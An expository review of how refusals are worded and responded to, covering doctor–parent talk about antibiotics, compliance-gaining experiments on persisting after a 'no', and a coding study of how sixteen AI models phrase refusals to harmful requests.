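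Resistance includes more than asking again for antibiotics. Parents seldom ask for them outright. Stivers and Tate cite a study of 360 children's visits in which parents openly lobbied for antibiotics in only 32. A doctor who rules out antibiotics is therefore usually refusing something nobody has requested. A parent who replies "So there's no medicine?" may want antibiotics, or just anything that would help.

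### What parents ask for after a no

Stivers argues that ruling out a treatment leads parents to resist because they still have a sick child and don't know what to do. In the recordings, parents most readily accepted a recommendation that gave them a definite next step, named a particular treatment, and didn't make the illness sound trivial. Telling parents that their child doesn't need antibiotics gives them no next step, and it can also suggest that they needn't have come.

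The parents' questions support this explanation. One mother, told that her child didn't need an antibiotic, asked about medicine she could give and was satisfied with over-the-counter Tylenol. Another asked what else she could give her daughter after the doctor advised against a cold remedy. Parents interviewed for *Qualitative interview study of parents' perspectives, concerns and experiences* said that when their doctor disagreed with them about antibiotics, they were frustrated and upset at the lack of relief for their child's symptoms.

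Some parents did argue specifically for antibiotics. After one doctor ruled them out, a father paused, said "Well", and explained at length that antibiotics had recently worked for him when he had a similar illness. His reply resembles the persuasion that follows refusals in everyday conversation, and a missing next step doesn't explain it as well. Alternatively, the doctor's wording may have introduced antibiotics as an option. In *Communication practices that encourage and constrain shared decision making in health-care encounters*, Land, Parry and Seymour (2017) reviewed 28 conversation-analytic publications and found doctors ruling out a treatment in eight of them, in primary care, orthopaedics and mental health. They note that ruling out a treatment presents it as something the patient knows about, could expect and may prefer.

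One of Stivers' cases shows how long the exchange can become even when the parent never mentions antibiotics. A doctor tells a mother that her daughter doesn't need them, but the mother doesn't accept this. He then recommends Robitussin, a cough medicine sold without a prescription, but adds "just", which makes it sound like a poor substitute. She doesn't respond. He takes this to mean that she has already tried it and found it inadequate. She says her daughter is uncomfortable and needs "something a little bit", then stops. Stivers thinks the next word would have been "stronger". The doctor agrees that the girl needs cough medicine but doesn't name a different one. The mother asks what she can give for the congestion. He suggests Robitussin PE, and she says "Oh okay."

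The doctor made it clear from the start that he would not prescribe antibiotics, but what the mother would get instead was still negotiable. She kept resisting until he named a product for the symptom that worried her. Her unfinished request for something stronger was also easy to mistake for a request for antibiotics.

In 24 of the 29 visits where the doctor began by ruling out a treatment, the doctor went on to recommend something else. In most of these, the second recommendation came only after the parent had failed to accept that the treatment was ruled out, so it could sound like a concession. One doctor had just finished ruling out antibiotics when the sick boy objected and began to complain about his symptoms. The doctor said he was going to get to that in a minute. He may well have planned to, but he hadn't told the family at the start that more was coming.

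A late recommendation could also fail because it was vague. One doctor ruled out antibiotics and then proposed medicine for a girl's stuffy nose, cough and fever without naming any. The mother asked, "just over the counter?" He offered to mark his favourites for her and set out a specific plan, which she accepted. An alternative offer seems to help the parent more when it addresses the problem that led to the visit than when it only softens the refusal.

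### From a question to a prescription

Stivers' article describes the pattern through examples and doesn't count how often parents resisted each kind of recommendation. *Ruling Out the Need for Antibiotics* (2006), by Mangione-Smith, Elliott, Stivers and colleagues, provides those figures. The team coded 522 visits from the same recording project, which involved 38 paediatricians in Los Angeles. Before the visit, parents filled out a questionnaire about whether their child needed antibiotics. Afterwards, the doctors reported whether they thought the parent had expected antibiotics.

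When the doctor ruled out antibiotics, an estimated 41.4% of parents questioned the treatment plan, compared with 17.4% when the doctor didn't. The estimates adjust for the child's age, the doctor's age and the family's education and income. This is probably the best evidence from recorded human conversation that people respond differently to different forms of refusal, but it rests on only about 50 visits in which the doctor ruled out antibiotics. The comparison also leaves out African American parents, because none of them questioned a plan without antibiotics and the statistical model couldn't handle a group with no variation.

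The researchers then looked at what followed from the questioning. Each row of the table gives a separate comparison, in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval.

| When this happened | This was more likely | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor ruled out antibiotics | The parent questioned the plan | 24.0 (7.7 to 40.3) |
| The parent questioned the plan | The doctor thought the parent expected antibiotics | 20.2 (6.3 to 34.0) |
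| The doctor thought the parent expected antibiotics | The doctor prescribed them for a viral illness | 31.7 (16.0 to 47.3) |

Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 34% of viral cases when they thought the parents expected them, compared with only about 2% when they didn't think so. They were often wrong about what parents expected. About 64% of the parents had said beforehand that antibiotics were probably or definitely necessary, but the doctors thought parents expected them in only 22% of visits. Parents who questioned the plan were no more likely than others to have wanted antibiotics. The doctors apparently took questions as a sign of pressure, though many parents may only have been asking what to do.

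The three links are associations. If all of them were causal, ruling out antibiotics would raise the rate of unnecessary prescriptions by about 1.5 percentage points through this route (0.24 × 0.202 × 0.317), compared with an overall prescribing rate of 16% in the viral cases studied. The form of the refusal may therefore have a large effect on the next turn but only a small one on the final decision.

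There is good reason to doubt that all three links are fully causal. Stivers notes that doctors are more likely to rule out antibiotics when a parent has already suggested a bacterial illness, for example by saying it might be strep throat. Such a parent might have questioned the plan however the doctor worded it. But only 31 of the 522 parents made such a suggestion, and questioning was not linked to parents' earlier expectations, which also counts against this explanation. Still, doctors may have picked up other signs of doubt that the questionnaire and coding missed.

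The link between the doctor's belief and the prescription has a different weakness, because doctors reported what they thought the parent had expected only after the visit. A doctor who had just prescribed an antibiotic for a cold had a motive to remember the parent as wanting it. Parents' questioning was also harder to code than doctors' refusals. When a second person coded a sample of the visits, agreement was good on whether the doctor had ruled out antibiotics (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but only moderate on whether the parent had questioned the plan (0.55).

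Stivers and Tate report that Chinese doctors, like American ones, are more likely to prescribe antibiotics inappropriately when parents resist a treatment plan without them. Stivers and Tate are more cautious about whether a doctor's wording causes resistance. Parents are more likely to agree to vaccinations when the doctor announces that the child needs three shots than when the doctor asks whether they are comfortable with the shots. The question may make it easier to refuse, but doctors may also ask it mainly when they expect parents to object.

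### Whether to say first what will be done

Stivers suggested that doctors begin with a specific treatment and rule out antibiotics afterwards, because a parent who already has a plan has less reason to object. In one visit, a doctor recommended cough medicine, and the father agreed to it. When the doctor then said that the child didn't need antibiotics, the father responded favourably.

The example fits the proposal, but the father had already accepted the plan when the doctor mentioned antibiotics. Doctors may feel free to rule out antibiotics once a parent has agreed, and may do so earlier when they sense a disagreement. The order would then reflect how well the visit was going. Only 20 of the 252 doctors who began by saying what to do then ruled a treatment out, so the recordings contain few cases of the recommended order. Stivers presented the proposal as a hypothesis for later studies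 to test.

The first count went against the idea that recommending something else first reduces resistance. Mangione-Smith and colleagues found that parents questioned the plan more often when the doctor ruled out antibiotics, whether before or after recommending something else. This also weakens the idea that parents resist only because they lack a next step, since those who had already heard a positive recommendation had one. Mentioning antibiotics may prompt questions, or doctors may mention them when they suspect that the parent already has questions. There were so few visits of each kind that the study could have missed a modest benefit from the order.

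Ruling out antibiotics can also help settle a disagreement. In another of Stivers' cases, a doctor offered a mother one suggestion after another and got no more than a slight nod. He then said that antibiotics were unnecessary and could make the child worse. The mother responded by asking about the liquids he had recommended, so she was now considering his plan. In a different visit, the doctor explained that antibiotics wouldn't work against the illness. The parent agreed and mentioned a poster about it on the exam room wall. Neither the parent nor the doctor could change this reason for refusing, since antibiotics don't treat viruses.

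Orthopaedic surgeons also prepare patients before advising against an operation. Land and colleagues describe surgeons who first point out something that is going well, or explain what usually happens to people with the condition, so that the patient can work out that surgery is unlikely. This resembles the "well" and the delay before an everyday refusal, but it gives the patient more information. The recordings show that surgeons do this when they expect the patient to be disappointed, but not whether patients would have objected more to an immediate no.

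### Do doctors who use better wording prescribe less?

A later study recorded prescriptions but not what parents said in reply. Mangione-Smith, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Communication Practices and Antibiotic Use for Acute Respiratory Tract Infections in Children*, surveyed parents after visits to 28 doctors and other clinicians in the Seattle area. The parents reported whether the clinician had suggested ways to make the child feel better and whether the clinician had said that antibiotics wouldn't help. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 42 of the 794 visits with a viral diagnosis.

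| What the parent reported hearing | Visits | Risk of an antibiotic prescription compared with hearing neither (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Only things to do | 383 | 0.48 (0.24 to 0.95) |
| Only that antibiotics wouldn't help | 44 | 0.18 (0.02 to 1.43) |
| Both | 255 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Neither | 112 | 1 |

Visits were 85% less likely to end in an antibiotic prescription when the parent heard both than when the parent heard neither. Parents who heard both were also 16% more likely to give the visit a perfect score, while receiving antibiotics made no clear difference to the score.

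It is much weaker evidence that the wording reduces prescribing. A clinician who has decided to prescribe antibiotics has no reason to tell the parent that they won't help, so the decision may have determined the wording. The same problem affects the estimate for parents who heard only that antibiotics wouldn't help. That estimate is almost as low as the one for parents who heard both, although we would expect a larger gap if ruling out antibiotics on its own led to pressure and then to a prescription. Its interval is so wide that the true effect could be a large reduction or an increase.

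The parents also didn't reliably remember when a clinician had ruled out antibiotics. When the researchers compared the survey with 100 video-recorded visits, they found that parents had reported only 60% of these occasions. The survey also couldn't show which recommendation came first. Mangione-Smith, Zhou and colleagues thought the good results for the combination lent support to Stivers' proposal, but they acknowledged that the importance of the order remained unclear and that they had not established a causal link.

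A better test is to train clinicians in the wording and see whether they prescribe less. Kronman, Gerber and colleagues (2020) did this in *Reducing Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care for Respiratory Illness*, using the Dialogue Around Respiratory Illness Treatment (DART) programme. They randomly assigned 19 American practices to start the programme at different times, so that those still waiting could serve as a comparison. The trial covered 57 clinicians and 72,723 visits.

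The programme included online lessons on how to present treatment recommendations and follow-up plans, based partly on Stivers' work and the 2006 study. In the two to eight months after it ended, the probability of an antibiotic prescription was 7% lower than before across all the respiratory infections studied, and 40% lower for viral ones. Antibiotics are inappropriate for viral infections, so the trial is good evidence that the programme as a whole reduced unnecessary prescribing.

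But the programme also taught clinicians the prescribing guidelines and sent them reports comparing their prescribing with that of the clinicians who prescribed least. Sixteen of the 57 clinicians received the reports but didn't complete the lessons, including 14 who watched none. Prescribing for viral infections fell by 47% among these 16 and by 38% among those who completed the training. The two estimates are too imprecise to suggest that the lessons did harm, and the clinicians chose whether to watch. Still, the reports alone could account for most of the improvement. Kronman and colleagues measured prescriptions, so their results don't show whether clinicians changed what they said or whether parents asked fewer questions.

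They also cite a trial in 246 European practices in which online training in communication skills, without the other parts of the DART programme, reduced antibiotic prescribing for adults by 9%. This is better evidence that communication matters. But communication skills include more than how to word a refusal, and a lower prescribing rate doesn't show which skills helped. Once clinicians had decided against antibiotics, a direct test would randomly assign them to begin with either what to do or what the child doesn't need, and then record the parent's next turn.

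### Parents who simply say "okay"

In other settings, many patients accept a plain statement that they don't need antibiotics. *Antibiotic Prescribing and Doctor-Patient Communication During Consultations for Respiratory Tract Infections* analysed videos of out-of-hours consultations with general practitioners. The doctors often said outright that there was no reason to prescribe antibiotics, and usually added a reassuring finding from the examination or advice on treating the symptoms. A few patients asked directly whether they needed an antibiotic, and most accepted the answer once the doctor explained it.

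*Understanding the influence of parent-clinician communication on antibiotic prescribing for children* (Cabral, Horwood and colleagues, 2019) found little sign of conflict in 56 videoed consultations in England for children with coughs and other respiratory symptoms. In 43 of them (77%), the parent acknowledged the recommendation with only a nod or a word or two, and in three the parent actively welcomed it. One of these mothers, told that her daughter didn't need antibiotics that day, said she would rather the girl didn't have them. Parents resisted in six consultations (11%) and gave no clear response in the other four.

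These figures cover all the recommendations, including the 12 for antibiotics. Of the six parents who resisted, four wanted more advice on treating symptoms, and one asked why the doctor thought antibiotics were necessary. Only one of the six was responding to a plan that explicitly ruled out antibiotics. Cabral and colleagues concluded that the parents were trying to understand the recommendation rather than challenge it. They found no clear relationship between how parents communicated and whether the clinician prescribed antibiotics. In 11 of the 12 antibiotic cases, the clinician linked the prescription to something specific, such as chest sounds or a long fever.

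The English and American results are closer than they appear, since most parents in both countries accept the plan. Parents in Los Angeles questioned 16% of the plans that didn't initially include antibiotics, and Stivers and Tate give a range of 10% to 22% for active resistance in primary care. Some of the English acknowledgements might also count as passive resistance in Stivers' analysis, where a quiet or minimal response can show reluctance. Cabral and colleagues didn't compare parents' responses to different wordings. Only one parent in their study resisted a plan without antibiotics, so they couldn't have tested whether such resistance leads to prescriptions.

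That one case does resemble the American pattern. A GP told a father that ear infections like his daughter's usually clear up within five days and that antibiotics wouldn't speed this up. The father asked what he should do if she wasn't better by then, and mentioned that same-day appointments were hard to get. The GP gave him a prescription for antibiotics to use after five days if she still needed them.

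## Experiments on the reason given: does an explanation invite another try?

Sam's reason for refusing, that the car was at the garage, gave Dana an obstacle she could try to remove. The idea that requesters deal with obstacles is older than most research on what they do after a refusal. *How to Make Requests That Overcome Obstacles to Compliance* (Francik and Clark, 1985) applied it to the wording of requests. For example, Dana might ask Sam, "Is your car free on Saturday?" before she asks for a lift, because the car seems the most likely problem. She is guessing at that stage, but she no longer has to guess once Sam has refused and given a reason.

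Dana's next move should then depend on the kind of reason Sam gives. Experimenters have mostly compared three kinds. Sam may be *unable* to help because the car is at the garage. The lift may be too much of an *imposition* because the airport is two hours away. Or Sam may be *unwilling* and just not feel like driving. If Sam is unable to help, Dana can supply what Sam lacks. If the lift is too much of an imposition, she can ask for one to the station instead. If Sam is unwilling, she has no practical problem to solve and would have to change Sam's mind.

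### "I can't" and "I don't want to"

*Responding to Rejected Requests* (Ifert and Roloff, 1996) examined whether persistence and the type of response depend on the obstacle. A related study, *Responding to refusals of requests*, distinguished four reactions: the desire to persist, attempts to persuade, inquiries, and forgiving statements. The distinction is useful because Dana may badly want the lift and still tell Sam not to worry about it. Men and women persisted in similar ways.

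*Overcoming expressed obstacles to compliance* compared the three reasons. Requesters who were better at reading people's expressions and adapting how they came across were more likely to keep persuading when the other person was unwilling than when the person was unable or found the request an imposition. They were also less likely to try to protect face. The abstracts of both studies give only the direction of the results, not the number of participants or the size of any difference.

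This doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the obstacle idea, in which a concrete, fixable problem is the best invitation to try again. The idea could still hold if each reason invites a different kind of attempt. Persuasion might work on an unwilling person, whereas Dana would respond to the broken-down car by offering hers, which isn't really an attempt to change Sam's mind. A measure of persuasion alone could miss that offer.

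But "I don't want to" may also draw more argument because it is more offensive. Later research on politeness found that requesters wanted more strongly to persist, and used more persuasion, when a refusal was a greater threat to their face. If so, softening a refusal could reduce the pressure on the refuser, not increase it as critics of softened refusals fear.

People seem to choose reasons that are less likely to offend. In *A closer look at explanations in refusals*, Fang and Zhao (2026) asked 100 Chinese university students to write refusals in response to descriptions of social situations. The students mostly cited causes beyond their control. Fang and Zhao connect this with work by Weiner and colleagues (1987), who found that reasons such as a broken-down car cause less anger than "I didn't want to go". However, the students were writing to imaginary people, so nobody replied.

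A refusal without any reason can also make people angry. Cruz (2015), in *Anger, Goals, and Compliance-Gaining*, reviews research on what people do after a *rebuff*, or bare refusal. In settings as different as child discipline and the recruitment of campaign volunteers, those who keep trying tend to start with friendly tactics and move to harsher ones. In Cruz's own experiment, participants gave instructions to a partner who was secretly working with the experimenter and either cooperated or didn't. Anger explained the harsher messages well, but changes in the participants' goals did not.

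Cruz's model excludes people who give up by design, so it describes how people persist after a bare refusal but can't show whether more of them persist than after an explained one. A partner who fails to follow instructions also hasn't quite said no, so the experiment is only a rough guide to spoken refusals.

### Asking "why not?"

Boster and colleagues (2009) developed a persuasion technique called *dump-and-chase*, in which a requester responds to an unexplained refusal by asking "Why not?" Once the other person gives a reason, the requester argues that it needn't prevent a yes. If the person explained the refusal without being asked, the requester goes straight to answering the objection.

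Boster and colleagues compared dump-and-chase with other techniques in two experiments. In the first, someone asked passers-by to watch a bicycle for about ten minutes. In the second, members of a supposed theatre troupe were handing out brochures about sexuality issues and asked passers-by to hand some out too at some point in the following week. The other techniques included asking for more than the requester wanted and then for less, and adding an almost empty justification to the request, such as "because I cannot watch it". The second experiment also tested asking passers-by to agree first to something small, wearing a sticker.

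The percentages who agreed come from a secondary summary, PsyBlog's *Don't Take No For An Answer*.

| Technique | Watch the bicycle (60 people) | Hand out brochures (67 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask "why not?" and answer objections | 60% | 50% |
| Ask for more, then less | 20% | 36% |
| Add an empty justification | 45% | 13% |
| Ask for something small first | Not tested | 26% |

The gap between 60% and 20% overstates the effect of dump-and-chase. In the bicycle experiment, 40% of that group had already agreed to the plain request before anyone asked them why not. If the three groups were equal in size, 8 of 20 people agreed at once, and 4 of the other 12 changed their minds. Asking for more first may have done badly for a reason specific to the bicycle request. People may have doubted that someone who had just asked for 20 minutes would be back in ten.

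The statistical support is also limited. In the first experiment, dump-and-chase clearly beat asking for more and then less, but did about as well as the empty justification. In the second, it clearly beat only the empty justification. The second experiment averaged fewer than 20 people per group, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

The experiments also lacked a condition in which the requester simply asked again. Boster and colleagues suspected that persistence itself might work, by making the request seem urgent or by arousing guilt and sympathy. If so, the four people who first refused to watch the bicycle and then agreed might also have agreed if the requester had only said "Oh, please", and the reasons they gave for refusing would have had little effect.

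A person who says "I've got a class" implies that they would help if they didn't have one. If the requester points out that ten minutes is enough time, the person has to agree, find another reason, or admit to being unwilling. Agreeing may be the least embarrassing option, even if the class was only an excuse. The technique could therefore work by removing a real obstacle or by using up someone's excuses, and the compliance rates don't show which.

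Even so, dump-and-chase shows a weakness in the advice to refuse without explaining, because the requester can ask why. The refuser then has to give a reason or refuse to give one, which may be harder than saying no the first time.

### How likely is a later yes?

Whether it makes sense to ask again depends partly on how likely the other person is to agree. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (Newark, Flynn and Bohns, 2014) tested whether people judge this well. Nineteen Stanford students each approached 15 strangers outside the student union, 285 in all. They asked each stranger to fill out a one-page questionnaire and then, whatever the answer, to post a letter.

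Before starting, the students predicted how many people would agree. They predicted 34% for the questionnaire, and 33% agreed. But they expected only 18% of those who refused the questionnaire to post the letter, and 43% did.

This is good evidence that the students were too pessimistic. The rate of agreement rose from 33% to 43%, but this is weaker evidence that refusing once makes people more likely to help, because the two favours were different and no group of strangers heard only the request about the letter. A separate sample had rated the favours as about equally large, but those raters weren't already heading toward a post office. The students also gave no reason for the first request, but introduced the second with "Since you're heading toward the post office", which made it sound easy.

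The second request wasn't a re-request, because the favours were different. Cialdini and colleagues (1975) got a very different result with two much more similar requests. They asked 24 people to take a group of youngsters at risk of turning to crime on a two-hour trip to a museum, then asked them to take the same group to the zoo for two hours. Sixteen refused the museum trip, and only one of those 16 agreed to the zoo.

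Another experimenter visited students in their dormitories to ask for help for a blind friend, who needed people to complete a half-hour survey and to record five pages of a textbook. The experimenter alternated which request students heard first. About 49% agreed to the first request. Among those who refused, 58% agreed to the second request when it came immediately, compared with 39% when it came two or three days later.

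| What the person heard after refusing | How many then agreed |
|---|---|
| The same favour again, with objections answered (bicycle) | About 4 of 12 |
| A very similar favour (museum, then zoo) | 1 of 16 |
| A different favour of similar size (questionnaire, then letter) | 43% on average |
| A different favour, immediately (blind student) | 59 of 102 |
| A different favour, two or three days later (blind student) | 40 of 103 |

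The obstacle idea is a plausible explanation for much of this variation. Someone with no time for a questionnaire can still drop off a letter on the way, so the reason for the first refusal doesn't apply to the second request. It does still apply when someone who can't spare two hours on Saturday for a museum is asked to spend them at the zoo instead. But the experimenters didn't vary the reasons, and some favours, such as supervising youngsters for an afternoon, also demanded more than others.

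The drop after a delay suggests that practical obstacles aren't the only factor. The survey was no harder two days later, but the students may no longer have felt bad about turning someone down.

### Asking for less

Reducing a request is one of the most studied responses to a refusal. In the *door-in-the-face* technique, the requester starts with a favour so large that almost everyone refuses, then asks for the smaller one they wanted all along. Cialdini and colleagues introduced it in the same 1975 article and used the museum and zoo requests to test whether simply asking twice would work as well. It didn't, so they concluded that the requester's concession mattered, because when one person lowers a demand, the other feels some obligation to give way too. Other researchers think the refusal makes people feel guilty and that agreeing to the smaller favour relieves the guilt.

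Genschow and colleagues (2021) replicated the basic effect more than 40 years after the original experiment with 72 students, according to SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*. FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, reports similarly high compliance rates in both experiments.

Getting someone to agree is easier than getting them to follow through. The University at Buffalo (2012) reported that Feeley and colleagues pooled earlier experiments and found the technique much better than a simple request at securing a verbal promise. Its correlation with what people actually did was only 0.126, too small for the researchers to rule out chance. So when we count next turns, a follow-up request that gets a yes may not have got the requester any help.

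The technique also depends on who makes the second request. In *To comply or not comply* (1975), about 22% of people who had first heard a large request agreed to a moderate one from a different organisation, compared with 33% of people who had heard no earlier request. The second organisation hadn't reduced its demands, so nobody owed it a concession. The result also fits the theory behind the experiment, that people who turn down a request come to see themselves as unhelpful.

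UT Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) reports that after rejecting an extreme request, people who tend to think in abstract terms rated themselves as more selfish than concrete thinkers did. In three further experiments with 710 people, the door-in-the-face technique, which follows an extreme request with a smaller one, worked less well on the abstract thinkers. Perhaps they saw their refusal as a sign of what they were like, while the concrete thinkers saw it as a response to one unreasonable request.

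Asking for less can also backfire when people refused the first request for a reason other than its size. Magdalena Paska (2002) asked drivers in a supermarket car park to sign a petition to abolish the parking spaces reserved for disabled people, and 37.5% signed. Paska first asked other drivers to help collect signatures. All of them refused, and when Paska then asked them just to sign, 12.5% did. A similar experiment with students, about ending public support for homeless people, had the same pattern.

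Drivers who objected to the campaign itself would have objected to signing the petition for the same reason they objected to collecting signatures. Being asked to campaign may also have made them think about the issue, which they might not have done if simply asked to sign. A moral reason like this is closer to the judgemental refusals that Li and colleagues found in AI models than to Sam's trouble with the car. A smaller request doesn't address the objection unless it also removes what made the original request objectionable.

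### Why people may give up anyway

Newark and colleagues think that many people who are refused don't ask again, despite a fair chance of getting a yes, because they misread the refusal. In an online study, 178 adults imagined a small favour being refused and then a second request of similar size. Those who imagined asking thought the first refusal made a second refusal slightly more likely, while those who imagined refusing thought it made them more likely to say yes.

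Two further studies looked for the cause. In one, adults recalled a favour that someone had refused and imagined another request to the same person. People who had refused said it would be uncomfortable to refuse again, while people who had been turned down expected much less discomfort. In the other study, which involved larger favours such as a day's help with moving house, the people asking attributed the refusal to character. They rated the person who had turned them down as less helpful and generous, and this went with lower expectations that the person would agree to a second request. The refusers still considered themselves helpful.

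A reason could change what the requester concludes from a refusal. "My car's at the garage" gives Dana an explanation that has nothing to do with Sam's character, so she might be more optimistic about asking for something else. Newark and colleagues ask whether people would predict better if the refuser expressed regret, gave reasons or offered to help another time, but they didn't test this.

An explanation can also make asking again more awkward. If Dana suggests that Sam borrow a car, Sam may think she doubts the excuse or doesn't care how much trouble she causes. A requester who sees how to solve the problem might therefore keep quiet out of politeness. After a bare "no", Dana can ask "Why not?" without contradicting anything Sam has said, although the question may still sound pushy.

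Explanations could make a second request more likely to succeed without making people more likely to ask again. Suppose 100 people receive an explained refusal, 20 ask again, and 10 of those get a yes. Another 100 receive a bare refusal, 30 ask again, and six get a yes. Asking again succeeds half the time after an explanation and a fifth of the time without one, yet fewer people ask again after an explanation. These invented figures show why the success of a technique that uses reasons doesn't prove that giving reasons makes people more likely to try again.

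The street experiments can't show how many people would have tried again by choice, because Boster's requesters were told to persist and Newark's students had to ask for the second favour whatever the answer to the first. They measure how people who refuse a stranger's small request respond when pressed further within a few minutes. They are better evidence of that than people's predictions of their own behaviour would be. Newark's accuracy result depends on having both predictions and observed behaviour.

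With imagined scenarios, an experimenter can keep the request and the relationship the same, change only the reason, and let the participant decide whether to ask again. But a participant who writes "I'd offer to lend her my car" doesn't actually have to lend a car or catch a flight, and doesn't risk annoying a neighbour. This artificial setting probably affects some reasons more than others, which would distort the comparison between them. For example, "I don't want to" is likely to hurt more when a friend says it than when it appears on a questionnaire.

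## How sixteen AI models word their refusals

A refusal from an AI assistant must contain something like hesitation, softening or reasons to give users the openings that conversation analysts describe. Li and colleagues looked for these features in 3,200 replies to harmful requests. They found many reasons and alternatives, no hedges, and hardly any apologies from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models.

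### The requests and the coding

Li and colleagues took 132 of their 200 requests from SORRY-Bench, a test set of requests that models ought to refuse, and 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The requests covered 14 categories of harm, such as violent crime, hate, defamation and self-harm, with 10 to 25 in each. They sent every request to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Qwen. Four of the models answered the whole set twice, once directly and once in a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the request before it replies. Counting the two modes separately makes sixteen models.

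The coding had three layers. The first recorded whether a reply gave the user all, part or none of what they had asked for. Only the content mattered, so a reply that announced a refusal and then supplied the material counted as compliance. Replies that supplied none of what the user had asked for went on to the other two layers.

The second layer recorded the main reason given for refusing. The stated reason could be that the model was unable to help, that its rules didn't allow it, or that the request was harmful, illegal or wrong. Refusals that gave no reason formed a fourth category. When a reply gave several reasons, the coders chose the one nearest the refusal marker.

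The third layer covered wording. Coders marked a refusal as explicit if it directly ruled out the action, as in "I can't help with that", and implicit if it only expressed reluctance or left the user to infer the refusal. They also looked for eleven other features, including apologies, hedges, criticism of the request and alternative offers.

Under this scheme, the reason in Sam's answer to Dana would be coded as inability, because the car is at the garage. "I don't think I can" is nearly identical to one of the codebook's examples of a hedge, and it would make the refusal implicit. The taxi would count as an alternative offer. The half-second of silence and the "Well" would not be coded, because an explanatory preface has to say something specific about the request.

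Two of the researchers separately coded 100 of the replies and agreed on every action, every reason, and nearly all the wording. They had refined the codebook through three rounds of practice and discussion, so other users might agree less often.

An AI model, GPT-5.5, then coded the full set. On the 100 replies that people had coded, it matched their final decisions 95% of the time for the action and 94% for the reason. Agreement on the wording varied. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, it was above 0.9 for apologies and alternative offers, but only about 0.6 for whether the reply actually provided an alternative and whether it presented some other action as more proper, and 0.55 for explanatory prefaces.

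Prefaces were hard to check partly because there were so few. When Li and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge, it missed both prefaces that the human coders had found in the replies it coded, and marked one that they hadn't. The coders were told to leave out any feature they were unsure about, so the study may undercount subtle softening.

The overall pattern held when the researchers collected new replies from 13 of the models in August 2026, using 262 requests, 124 of them new. The rates of the features differed from the first set by about three percentage points on average.

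### Firm refusals with reasons

The models complied fully with 17% of the requests and partly with another 4%. In 2% of cases the company's filter blocked the exchange, so the user would have received no reply from the model. Li and colleagues point out that this is the barest refusal possible, but they left these cases out of the later coding. The remaining 77%, or 2,461 replies, were refusals.

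Of the refusals, 90% were explicit, none contained a hedge, and about 3% put an explanation before the refusal marker. The reason was ethical in 70%, the model's own rules in 6%, and inability in 1%. The other 23% were bare refusals. The models offered to do something else in 55% and provided some other help in 39%. A reply could do both, so the two figures can't be added.

The averages hide large differences between models. For eight of the sixteen models, the table gives the percentage of refusals with each feature.

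| Model | No reason | Apology | Criticises the request | Offers something else | Provides something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 94 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 40 | 55 | 52 | 66 |
| GPT-5.3 | 9 | 4 | 61 | 85 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 | 40 | 88 | 76 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 78 | 56 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 91 | 13 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 0 | 11 | 33 | 7 |
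| Qwen3-32B | 18 | 61 | 72 | 52 | 45 |

Three older models (GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1) produced 390 of the 567 bare refusals. Most of GPT-4o's were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Without these three models, 9% of the refusals were bare and 84% gave an ethical reason. The 23% figure therefore reflects the models of 2024 more than later ones.

A reason can be very short. The codebook's examples of ethical refusals include "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone." The reason here is only a description of what the user asked for. The user can see what the objection is, but gets much less information than Sam gave Dana about the car.

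The figure for offers also needs some care because it includes closing lines such as "Is there something else I can help you with?", which, unlike Sam's taxi, propose nothing in particular. Help that the model provides is closer to what the mothers in the antibiotic studies wanted. In one of the codebook's examples, the model refuses to help someone hack into an account and then explains how to secure their own. That may be all the user needs if they were worried about their own account, but it is no use if they wanted to read someone else's messages. Li and colleagues recorded whether a model provided an alternative, but not whether the alternative was useful.

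### Apologies and moral language

Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, studied how chatbots talk about right and wrong when they refuse unsafe requests. The refusals tended to open with an apology, then become more confrontational, advising users about what was "important" and "not appropriate". An apology usually puts the blame for a refusal on the person refusing, but the moral language that followed shifted it back to the user.

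In one example that Li and colleagues used to train their AI judge, a user asks Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, for code to make a fake login page. The reply begins with an apology, followed by a refusal and a statement that making such a page would be unethical and probably illegal.

Refusals don't always combine an apology with criticism of the request. GPT-4o apologised in almost every refusal but seldom criticised the request. GPT-5.3 almost never apologised but criticised the request in 61% of its refusals. Qwen3-32B often did both.

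At OpenAI, the share of refusals with an apology fell from 94% for GPT-4o to 40% for GPT-5 and 4% for GPT-5.3. At Anthropic, it was above 90% for Claude Opus 3, which answered the same requests separately from the main sixteen models, and fell to 40% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0–1% for its early 2026 models. The count includes "unfortunately" and "I'm afraid", so the drop isn't due to newer models replacing "sorry" with those phrases.

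The change was recent, and it quickly made some descriptions of chatbots out of date. In July 2025, *Who's Sorry Now* still described ChatGPT and Claude as frequently apologising for refusals, which fits GPT-4o well but does not fit GPT-5.3 at all.

The trend rests on only three or four models from each company, and some of the Anthropic models differ in size as well as age. It also isn't universal, since the Llama 3.1 models, which date from 2024, never apologised, and Qwen3-32B still apologised in most of its refusals. Li and colleagues ask whether the companies wanted firmer refusals or whether the apologies disappeared as a side effect of other training, but the replies alone can't show which.

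Losing the apology probably makes little difference to what a user can do next, because "I'm sorry" doesn't tell Dana what to change in the request, whether it comes from Sam or a chatbot. The criticism may matter more, because the research on politeness linked greater threats to face with a stronger wish to persist. A user who feels accused may answer "I'm not trying to hurt anyone", which is partly a protest and partly a new justification for the request.

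When one user asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were thinking about harming others. Li and colleagues coded this as empathy, but they suspect that such remarks can make users feel condemned and provoke them to contest the refusal. Nobody has shown that this happens with the refusals in their study.

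### What delay could mean in writing

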